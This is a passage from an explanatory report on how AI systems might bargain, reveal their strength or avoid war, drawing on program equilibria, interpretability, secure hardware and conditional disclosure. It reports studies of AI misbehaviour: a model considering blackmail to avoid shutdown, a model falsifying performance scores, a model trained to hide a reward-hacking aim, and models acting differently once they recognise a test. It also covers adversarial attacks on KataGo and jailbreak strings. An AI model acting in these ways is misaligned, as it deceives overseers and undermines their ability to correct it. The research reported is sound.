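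Whether a demonstration prevents a fight depends on how well success on the range predicts real strength. In the running example at q = 0.4, 40 out of 100 Bs are strong. Suppose all 40 pass the test, along with 20 weak ones that do well on the range but have no way into A's networks. A B that passes is then strong with probability 0.67, so A offers 0.5 to those that pass and 0.2 to the rest, and nobody fights. If 40 weak Bs pass instead of 20, the probability falls to 0.5. A then offers 0.2 to everyone, and the 40 strong Bs fight, as they would have without the test.

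Easy tests make this problem worse. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics questioned the alarm about Mythos because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. The models may be equally capable, but a test that both pass easily could not show which was better. According to The Decoder, the latest models have reached the ceiling of AISI's test environment. The improvement between two versions of Mythos also suggests that results can go out of date quickly.

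B may also choose its demonstrations to mislead. It could show great skill against one kind of network to persuade A to move its defenders there and leave another kind exposed. France misled Britain in a similar way in 1756. This would be harder if an independent tester chose the targets.

A more realistic range would resolve some of these doubts. The tester could add active defenders and copy the layout of A's own networks, so that B's success would be better evidence that it could succeed in a real attack. But A would have to give the tester a detailed map of those networks, and if B obtained the map, it could use it to plan the attack.

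## Reading another system's code or internal workings

A rival that tests an AI system learns only how the system behaves in the test. If the rival could read the system's code or examine its internal workings, it might learn what the system would do in untested situations. Theorists first studied this possibility with programs short enough to read in full.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the ordinary game, they both defect.

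Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, which leaves Bob with at most 1. The same is true for Alice, so neither can gain by changing programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this situation a program equilibrium in 2004. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) traces the copy-only program back to a paper from 1984.

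A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if one player writes it in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs defect against each other.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead of its text. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it simply cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. Suppose Alice and Bob both use this program, and Alice's simulates Bob's. The simulated program then simulates Alice's, which cooperates by the 5 per cent chance. Bob's simulated program copies this, and Alice's real program copies Bob's. The chain contains 20 programs on average and can only end when one cooperates without simulating, so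 both players cooperate.

If Bob's program always defects, Alice's program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time. Bob then gets 1.2 on average, instead of the 3 he would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Simulating other programs is harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts almost two new ones on average, so the process may never end.

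A third kind of program cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) is an early paper on this approach. When two such programs meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system of logic can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself. So a proof of X exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Critch showed that this still works when the programs can search only for proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough.

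| Program | Against the same strategy in different code | Against a program that always defects | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-only | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Simulating | Cooperates | Cooperates 5% of the time | Cooperates |
| Proof-based | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

A program can have its opponent's full code and still be exploited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs the proof-based program, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, with a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. The proof-based program never cooperates with a defector, so it is the one that defects. The other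 program cooperates because it fails to find a proof of the defection in time.

### Trust in actions and hidden strength

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a pure commitment problem, so being able to trust the other player's action is enough to solve it. In the running example, A doesn't know how strong B is, and reading B's program might not reveal this. Suppose B submits a program that accepts a share of 0.5 or more and fights otherwise. The program commits B, like the public promise discussed earlier, so A can be sure what B will do. But A still can't tell whether B is strong, because a weak B could submit the same program.

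To solve the information problem, the program would also have to disclose something that a weak B couldn't copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton have studied this extension. Inspection could also help more directly if B is an AI system, because some of B's strength and willingness to fight would then depend on the code or network that A inspects.

### Can language models read strategies?

For a long time, people studied program games only in theory or with programs they wrote by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

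The researchers removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies so that the models could not rely on names such as "Tit For Tat". The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 88.0 per cent of these masked programs. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right on 84.2 per cent. The models were significantly less accurate when a program made random choices. This is a concern for bargaining, where a party may bluff only some of the time, and even a perfect reader of its code could learn only how often it bluffs.

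The test was fairly easy because it asked only how each program treated a friendly opponent. A rival would also want to know how the program responds to threats and low offers. Many of the strategies are also well known, so the models may have seen them in training. Newer models would probably score higher.

Suppose A could read B's strength with the same accuracy, judging strong and weak Bs correctly 88 per cent of the time. At q = 0.4, A would offer 0.5 to those it judged strong and 0.2 to the rest. It would fight only the strong Bs it misjudged, so the chance of a fight would fall from 40 per cent to about 5 per cent. At q = 0.65, however, A would offer everyone 0.5 without the reading, and nobody would fight. With the reading, it would offer 0.2 to those it judged weak, and the chance of a fight would rise to about 8 per cent.

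Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, and rewrote their programs over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception wherever it helped.

The agents told to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents. They tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones that often wrote feints (programs designed mainly to mislead), according to the GPT-4o model that classified the code. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to both other types.

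This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that readable code defeats deception. The deceivers were no more capable than their opponents, and a stronger model might hide a trap that a weaker one could not find. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which successful types became more common, either deceptive or cooperative agents could take over and remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff replaced both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment by Hutter in which agents that learned by trial and error failed to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other.

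The programs relied on reading the opponent's code mostly in the first round. In later rounds, they responded more to how the opponent had played. Two rivals in a single crisis would have no such history to use.

### When a program sees only part of its opponent

Rivals will rarely see each other's full code. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, each program receives only the probability that it is facing each possible opponent. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it is willing to cooperate with meets a threshold, which the researchers call the program's caution. They measure transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1.

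They tested this with eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every population they simulated reached it. When programs required a probability of 0.5, cooperation became possible at 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

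The sharp jump suggests that a little more openness can have no effect or a very large one. The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs and depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question in mathematical logic. Under the opposite answer, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but no longer at a single threshold. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

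More generally, information about an opponent helps only if it is tied to what the opponent will do. Suppose Bob can replace a cooperative program with one that defects but looks the same to Alice. Her program's action depends only on what it can observe, so it will still cooperate, and Bob gains. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can make such replacements, the outcomes of the program game are the same as if neither could see anything. Alice might know who built Bob's system, how large it is and what data its developer used, but this doesn't help her if Bob can make the same system fight or settle as he likes.

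### Words inside a neural network

A neural network has billions of numerical weights, and none corresponds to a rule such as "refuse any share below 0.5", so its strategy isn't written down anywhere. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to try to learn what it represents or will do.

Gurnee and colleagues published one such method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they find the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that word later. They can list the words whose patterns are strongest at any moment, including words the model never writes.

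Researchers read a list of words from Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings during a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail. In the test, the model plays an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As the model processed the emails about the affair, the list included "leverage" and "scandal". When it reached the shutdown notice, the list included "threat" and "survival". These words appeared before the model had written anything.

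The method can also reveal signs of dishonesty. When Claude Opus 4.6 altered a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, the method showed the word "manipulation" as the model entered the false figures. The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in its scoring system and to hide this aim. The method showed "reward" and "bias" as this model began its answers, even to unrelated questions, but never showed them in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

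If B's system claimed in bargaining to be strong while words such as "fake" and "trick" were prominent in its internal workings, A would have reason to doubt the claim. But A would need to know how often such words appear in an honest negotiator, since "bluff" could appear because an honest agent was considering whether A was bluffing.

### How far this is from reading a limit

Reading B's reservation value would require much more. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research, gives the most promising example. When the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the list. If an agent silently calculated the lowest price it would accept, that number might appear too.

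A would still have to work out whether the number was B's limit, B's next offer or B's guess about A's limit. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method lists concepts without showing how they are related. It also handles only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

The agent may never calculate a limit. It might reject 0.45 and accept 0.5 because of habits it learned in training. According to Anthropic, the patterns that the method reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model misnamed the language of a passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An agent that has practised thousands of negotiations might bargain just as automatically. Gurnee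 and colleagues make the same point about deception, and don't claim that they could see all of a model's strategic reasoning.

Many of today's agents, such as a buyer's agent whose owner would pay up to $1,000, get their limits from written instructions. These instructions are far easier to read than the agent's network, and another system trying to learn the limits would gain more from proof that the instructions are genuine than from reading the network.

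B might also fake the internal evidence. Claude can activate a concept internally when asked, so B could tell its agent to concentrate on victory while negotiating. Hiding a concept seems harder. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the internal pattern for that concept was weaker than when they told Claude to think about it, but still much stronger than when they had never mentioned it.

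Training may disguise a system more effectively. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to give ethical reflections when someone interrupted it and asked for them. Words such as "honest" and "ethical" then became more prominent even when nobody interrupted. The model also behaved more honestly, so this was not a disguise. But a developer might be able to produce the reassuring words without the better behaviour.

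### Is this the system that will act?

Even a perfect inspection is useless if B can show A one system and use another. This kind of replacement undermines cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. Attested chips and a published commitment to the weights, both described earlier, could help to show that B is using the network that A inspected, but they would also have to cover B's instructions, tools and stored memory. B could also retrain the system after the inspection, so A would need continuing proof.

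Clifton describes how two AI systems could avoid inspecting each other by building a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. If both took part in building it, neither would have to trust a copy supplied by the other. Each would still have to give the successor control of its weapons and other resources, because an old system that kept them could fight.

### Systems that recognise a test

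A could also put a copy of B's system through simulated crises and watch what it does. This fails if the system can tell a test from a real crisis. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can then behave well on every test and do anything elsewhere, so the tests have no deterrent effect.

The blackmail experiment shows that this is a practical concern. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's internal workings early in the scenario, and in 71 per cent of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the internal patterns for about thirty words and word fragments related to testing. After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180.

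It still refused in most of the runs, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. But a rival that relied on the original 180 runs would have missed the danger. The experiment also suggests how inspection and testing could work together. An inspector who can see that a system has recognised a test can discount the result or suppress the recognition. This would require deep access to the network, and suppressing so many patterns might change the system's behaviour in other ways.

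### Facts that are expensive to find

Clifton warns that verifying an AI system's willingness to fight may take too many resources, even with full access and no deception. Clifton's example is complex civilisations of AI systems in the far future, which a rival might understand only by simulating what they would do in different circumstances.

A milder form of the problem already exists. A would need to simulate almost 400 negotiations to estimate, within 5 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence, how likely an agent is to reject an offer. It would need to repeat these simulations for every offer and every kind of crisis that might matter, and each simulation of a long crisis could take a lot of computation.

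Duclaux and colleagues give an example in which the proof of a simple fact may be too long for a program to find. One program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is a particular program. When it meets the proof-based program from earlier, it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. But to establish that it will cooperate, the proof-based program must prove that its opponent's search will fail, using a proof within the same length limit as that search. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it doesn't, the proof-based program defects against an opponent that was going to cooperate.

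### The early period

Clifton's two other reasons for doubt apply mainly to an early period in which several developers or states have powerful AI systems. Current evidence fits the worry that AI systems will be able to start conflicts before they can inspect an opponent. Claude Mythos Preview has completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while Gurnee and colleagues' interpretability method produces lists of single words. More capable systems might speed up interpretability research, so the gap may not last.

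Clifton also worries about competition. Suppose a strong B could build a version of itself that A could inspect, but the work would delay its other projects. In the running example with an even split of the savings from peace, B gains 0.1 by proving its strength. If the delay would reduce its chance of winning by more than 0.1, B will stay opaque. A and B could agree to slow down while each built a more transparent system, but each would then have to check that the other had slowed down.

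### Access as a means of attack

An opponent with access to B's system can also search for inputs that make it fail. The best-known case is from the board game Go, where Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program in 2022 to beat KataGo, which is much stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. In its main attack, it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond until it was too late.

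To attack the Go program KataGo, the attackers had to be able to run its network on positions of their choice, as often as they liked, but they did not need its weights. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

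Language models have similar weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial models whose weights were secret.

Such failures are unusually easy to search for in Go, because an attacker can play millions of moves and the rules determine who has won. A war or a cyber conflict is much harder to simulate accurately. Still, before B agrees to an inspection, it has to consider that the inspection could expose such a failure. As with the delay, a strong B should refuse if it expects the inspection to lower its chance of winning by more than 0.1. B may not be able to estimate this loss well, because it doesn't know its own weaknesses, just as KataGo's developers didn't know about the encirclement attack.

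The inspection could expose a flaw that B cannot repair even after learning of it. If A's system resembles B's, an attack on that flaw may also work against A, which could make A hesitate to use it. Access could also show A the lowest offer B would accept, which would hurt B in bargaining even if they never fought.

B could limit the danger by answering a fixed number of questions instead of handing over a copy. A few hundred simulated negotiations might be enough to estimate how B's system responds to one kind of offer, whereas the attack on KataGo needed far more practice. A limit between the two would let A learn something about B's willingness to fight without giving A enough attempts to train an attacker. But the limit would offer little protection if A had already found an attack on a similar system, and A would still be uncertain how B's system behaves in rare situations A's questions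 didn't cover.

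## Disclosure on condition of an agreement

If a strong B lets A inspect it, A may learn where to attack as well as how strong B is. B could avoid this danger by disclosing only if A is already bound to use the information for a peaceful deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton work out what AI systems could achieve with this kind of conditional disclosure.

### A country with a weak point

In their example, B has a weak point in one of two places, and A thinks each place equally likely. A can strike either place, whether or not the two sides also go to war. Inspectors who assess B's strength will also find the weak point.

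In the running example, suppose a strike on B's weak point raises A's payoff by 0.1 and lowers B's by 0.3, and a strike on the wrong place lowers A's by 0.2. A blind strike would lower A's payoff by 0.05 on average, so A doesn't attempt one. If a strong B admits inspectors, A offers it 0.5 and then strikes the weak point, which leaves B with 0.2. B would also end up with 0.2 if it refused the offer and fought. If B instead stays silent and fights with its weak point still hidden, it can expect 0.5.

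Even a strong B therefore stays silent, so unravelling never starts, and at q = 0.4 A offers 0.2 and they fight. Splitting the savings from peace evenly wouldn't change this, because B would get 0.6 and then lose 0.3 of it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, shows that war follows below the same threshold, here 0.6, as in the model without a weak point.

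Now suppose B can disclose on condition that A is committed to giving B a share equal to its chance of winning and to not exploiting the weak point. A strong B then gets 0.6 and a weak B gets 0.3, without a fight.

B wouldn't need these conditions if it could prove only its strength, but sometimes the two facts are hard to separate. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village whose warriors are camped on a mountain, where warriors who camp higher up are tougher. Proving their toughness also narrows down their location, so weaker villages prefer to disclose nothing, and the outcome can be worse for both sides than a conditional deal. An AI system may have the same problem if an inspector can't examine any part of its neural network without seeing the rest.

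### Devices that check each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton suppose that each party submits a commitment device, which binds it in advance to disclose and act in ways that depend on the other party's device. Let μ be the deal the parties want, which may depend on their types, and let τ be a punishment. Each party submits the same device, d:

- if the other party's device is also d, disclose your type and carry out μ;
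- otherwise, disclose nothing and carry out τ.

The devices have to check each other's identity to avoid a deadlock. If each disclosed only after the other had, neither would ever disclose.

Which deals can such devices support? Let u(t, ·) be a party's expected payoff when its own type is t, averaged over the types the other party might be. A payoff x is feasible if some plan μ produces it for every type:

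x(t) = u(t, μ(t)).

It is interim individually rational if every type gets at least as much as it could get when the other party punishes it:

x(t) ≥ max u(t, a, τ),

where the maximum is over the party's own possible actions, a. "Interim" means that the party knows its own type but not the other's. The same punishment has to work against every type, since a party that refuses the deal won't have disclosed its type.

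DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, the usual name for a result that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria:

x is an equilibrium payoff if and only if x is feasible and interim individually rational.

This range always includes efficient outcomes, meaning those that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

At q = 0.4, B can hold A to 0.48 by refusing every offer and fighting. A can punish B by offering nothing and striking one of the two places at random, which reduces B's payoff by 0.15 on average. That leaves a strong B with 0.35 and a weak B with 0.05. The conditional deal keeps everyone well above these minimums, giving A an average of 0.58, a strong B 0.6 and a weak B 0.3.

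### Why the temptation to lie no longer matters

Earlier work by the economist Françoise Forges studied similar devices for parties that could not prove their types. Her equilibrium payoffs had to meet a further condition, called incentive compatibility. No type may gain by claiming to be another type, s:

x(t) ≥ u(t, μ(s)).

The conditional deal fails this test, because a weak B would get 0.6 instead of 0.3 by claiming to be strong. The same incentive is why every peaceful procedure in the running example had to give both types equal terms.

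The condition no longer applies when disclosure is verifiable. A weak B would still like the strong type's deal, but its device can disclose only its true type, and if B refuses to disclose, A's device punishes it. At q = 0.2, for example, no procedure that relied on B's word could guarantee peace, because A expected 0.54 from fighting and a strong B needed 0.5. With conditional disclosure, A averages 0.64 from the deal and has no reason to fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton make the same point about Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

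### The program version

Devices that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are as fragile as the copy-only program in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's program, which usually simulates its opponent and does what the opponent would do, but sometimes cooperates without running the simulation.

Their program simulates the other program and discloses if that program would disclose and keep to the deal. With a small probability, ε, it discloses without checking. If the other program doesn't disclose, it punishes that program. If the other program does disclose, it keeps to the deal as long as the other program would too, and occasionally keeps to it without checking whether the other program would.

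The programs need to make their unconditional moves together. If A's program kept to the deal while B's disclosed nothing, A wouldn't know whether the deal gave B 0.6 or 0.3. All programs at the same depth of simulation therefore read the same random number, which determines when they stop checking. The programs must not be able to detect their depth, or one of them could cooperate in simulations and cheat in the real game. A language model that recognises tests could do the same.

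A cheat can exploit the unconditional moves. A's program might refuse the deal and still learn B's weak point, because B's program happened to disclose without checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that nobody can gain more than

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by switching to another program, where ū is the largest payoff any player could get. In the running example ū is 1.1, for an A that takes the whole prize and also strikes the right place. If ε is 5 per cent, a cheat could gain up to 0.12, which is more than half of what peace saves. If ε is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.02.

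A smaller ε makes the calculation longer. The simulations generally end only when the random number triggers an unconditional move at two depths in a row, which takes about 400 levels on average when ε is 5 per cent and about 10,000 when it is 1 per cent. The number of simulations can also multiply at each level, so a practical version would have to store and reuse results. Because the program has to cut some simulations short, it also sometimes punishes an honest opponent. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe that neural networks could replace the program's fixed rules with learned strategies, but they do not specify how.

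### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes binding commitments, so conditional disclosure solves the information problem only if the parties have already solved a commitment problem. If A could strike after seeing the weak point, a strong B would again have to choose between silence and 0.2. The device therefore has to control A's weapons as well as its negotiator, for as long as the weak point exists.

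The theorem also assumes that no party can fake its type. A weak B that could forge the evidence would gain 0.3, as it did when the parties could only talk. An AI system therefore faces the earlier problem of proving that the system it shows is the one that will act.

The parties also need a random signal they both trust. For the theorem, they could use a natural source of randomness that both can observe. In the program version, the system that provides the signal must also track the depth of every simulation and hide it from the programs, so someone has to build and run that system.

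Finally, the parties have to choose the same deal. At q = 0.4, the efficient equilibria give A anything from 0.48 to 0.83 on average. If A's device accepts only a deal near the top of that range and B's accepts only one near the bottom, each will treat the other as a cheat and punish it, and they will fight even though both had offered to disclose everything. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that developers coordinate on deals in advance or make their systems flexible about which fair deals they accept.

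The theorem also applies to bad outcomes. A's original strategy of offering 0.2 and fighting every strong B gives A 0.60, a strong B 0.5 and a weak B 0.2. These payoffs are all above the minimums, so this outcome is also an equilibrium. A even prefers it to the conditional deal described above, which gives A only 0.58. Other deals would be better for everyone. For example, giving a strong B 0.55 and a weak B 0.22 would leave A with about 0.65 on average. But the theorem does not imply that the parties will reach such a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton also present their framework as an ideal standard that no current AI system or human institution meets.

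### Inspection in a sealed box

If B shares its code, A may be able to read B's secrets in it before any deal begins. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI system put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They report only what each device would disclose and do. If a copy tries to send out anything that another party's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

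If the box works, only B's own device can release B's weak point from it. The box isn't a mediator, because it makes no decisions about the deal. It doesn't guarantee that the copies are genuine or that the original systems will do what the copies reported.

The box could protect B better if it released only the agreed division. A would infer from B's share of 0.6 that B was strong, but it would not learn where B's weak point was, so B would no longer depend on A's promise not to attack it. A would have to accept the division without seeing the evidence, so it would need to trust its own copy's judgement.

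Secure multi-party computation could replace the box with cryptography. It lets several computers work out a result together from private inputs without any of them seeing the others' inputs. A and B could calculate a division based on B's strength without either of them, or anyone else, holding all the data. The inputs stay secret unless too many of the computers collude. But a weak B could still enter the figures of a strong one, so the parties would also need some proof of where the inputs came from.

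### Arrow's disclosure problem

Inventors face a similar difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in the 1960s. A buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After he revealed his marine chronometer, officials kept changing the conditions for the reward, and he waited about forty years for it.

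Their name for the solution is a play on NDA, a non-disclosure agreement. Each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The negotiation then has four steps:

1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price.
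3. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth 0.5 with the buyer's investment, and the seller could make 0.2 from it without the buyer. Without protection, the seller discloses nothing and gets 0.2. Inside the protected area, the agents split the extra 0.3 evenly, so the seller gets 0.35 and the buyer gets 0.15. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure and a sale are the only equilibrium outcome if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the hardware is secure enough.

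The model also includes agents that make random mistakes about the price. The seller's agent can reject a payment that is too low, and a budget cap limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay. In one case, where the seller should get 60 per cent of the value, the cap raises the error at which the buyer stops profiting on average from 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where the best invention is worth 1.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the invention works without revealing it, but Stephenson and colleagues argue that the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. A buyer looking for a forklift might get proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and then receive an elephant. Similarly, A might ask for proof that B's system can break into a test network, but not think to ask whether it needs weeks of preparation. An agent that can see the whole system is more likely to notice this.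 However, the agent can only judge what fits inside the computer. B could load an AI model for testing, but A's agent would have to assess an army or a factory from records that B might have falsified.

### Agents that forget

An AI agent's owner may be able to delete its memory of an inspection, which can't be done with a human inspector. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what parties could gain from such deletion by imagining a pill that erases a player's chosen memories. Others can see that the player has taken the pill, and the player can't recover the memories later.

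In one example about war, each country sends a general to inspect all the weapons at the other's bases. The generals negotiate based on what they saw, and then forget the details. Neither country can use what its general learned about the other's secret weapons or plans in a later attack, so both can be open.

Verifiably forgetting information can replace a promise not to use it, which nobody would believe. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop whose customer may return the next day. The customer's value for the product is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers the customer, its best first price is 0.3, and it charges 0.6 the next day if the customer bought. Customers who value the product at between 0.3 and 0.6 therefore refuse to buy on the first day, to avoid revealing how much they value it. The shop earns an average total of 0.45 per customer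 over the two days. If it verifiably forgets each customer, it can charge 0.5 on both days and earn an average total of 0.5.

This kind of forgetting is useful when A could counter the secret, as with the software flaw in the earlier example. If A's agent could confirm the flaw and then forget it, B could get 0.6 from a deal instead of fighting for 0.5. But A would still remember agreeing to those terms and could search its networks for the reason. If it found and repaired the flaw, it might want to renegotiate, so B would still need terms that are hard to undo.

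### If the hardware or the deletion fails

All these arrangements except secure computation rely on some physical seal. Protected chips have the same weakness between enemies as the attested hardware described earlier. If A hosts the negotiation, B has to trust A not to tamper with the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used design, adds that the chip's signed record proves which program it loaded, but not that the program works correctly. A mistake in the deletion code could therefore leave B's secrets undeleted.

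Tampering with a server can be cheap. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers used a device costing under $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD chips. These included keys that the chips use to sign their records, taken from fully updated machines. An attacker with such keys could run an AI system without protection while the records showed that it was protected. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the weakness. Preventing physical access isn't always enough, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root signing secret from an older generation of AMD chips using software alone.

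A broken seal can hurt either side. If A has broken it, B's agent may reveal the weak point to a machine that records everything. If B has the signing keys, a weak B could forge a record that the sealed program found it strong. Once A suspected this, it would treat such records as cheap talk and go back to offering 0.2.

B can still accept some risk of a leak. Suppose the deal gives a strong B 0.6, fighting gives it 0.5, and a leak would let A strike the weak point and reduce B's payoff by 0.3. B prefers the deal as long as the chance of a leak is below one third. If the deal gives B 0.55, the chance must be below one sixth. If A makes the final offer and gives B only 0.5, any chance of a leak keeps B silent. B may find it hard to estimate this chance, because A would hide a successful attack and nobody can observe the absence of a secret copy.

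Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among protected machines from several providers, so thieves would have to break into more than one. They calculate a limit on the value such a system can protect, which depends on how many providers would have to collude, how likely they are to get caught and how large the penalty is. If an invention is worth more than the limit, the seller should reveal only part of it. This works for commercial secrets, where a court can impose the penalty. But a government that could win a war with a stolen secret might not be deterred by any penalty a provider could face. A and B could use machines in a neutral country, but they would then depend on the kind of trusted third party DiGiovanni and Clifton hoped to avoid.

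### Would the agents use the protection?

Even a perfectly sealed environment helps only if the agents inside disclose more because of it. In 2,000 runs, Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to sell inventions to an investor's agent. A judge model scored how much each seller revealed, from 0 to 1.

| What the seller's agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
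|---|---|
| It was not in a protected environment | 0.30 |
| It was in a protected environment, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was in a protected environment, and the check passed | 0.47 |
| It was in a protected environment, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. A successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but three models revealed less than they had when given only the unproven claim, and GPT-4o's score fell by 71 per cent. On average, the unproven claim accounted for most of the increase in disclosure, so a rival might get an agent to disclose secrets simply by telling it that the environment is safe.

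The experiment simulated the check instead of using real protected hardware, and a model may hold back for reasons unrelated to security. Still, the result agrees with an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park, who let language models negotiate under similar protection in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. They expected more cooperation, but the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances.

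An owner could avoid relying on the agent's judgement by having ordinary software check the hardware's record and release the secret only if the check passes. The agent would still have to bargain well with the secret, and the software would still accept a record signed with a stolen key.

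## How revealed limits are exploited in bargaining

B might still want to keep its secrets even if A could never use them in a fight. Revealing the smallest share it would accept can leave B with less from a peaceful deal, even when doing so prevents no war.

### What a weak B loses

In the running example at q = 0.7, most Bs are strong, so A offers everyone 0.5 and nobody fights. Suppose A then learns that a particular B is weak. A offers it 0.2 instead, and B accepts because it expects no more than that from fighting. Learning this shifts 0.3 from B to A but doesn't reduce the chance of war, which was already zero.

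At q = 0.4, A offers every B 0.2 anyway, so a weak B loses nothing by disclosing its type. If A knew B's type, it would avoid the fights with strong Bs. In this example, a weak B has reason to resist inspection only when inspection would not prevent any fights, so its resistance is not evidence that it plans to fight.

How much B loses depends on how the two sides divide what they save by not fighting. The table shows B's share at q = 0.7. Under an even split, if A doesn't know B's type, it gives B the average of what it would give the two types.

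| Division rule | B's share if its type is hidden | Weak B's share if revealed | Strong B's share if revealed | B's average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the final offer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| Even split of the savings | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B makes the final offer | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |

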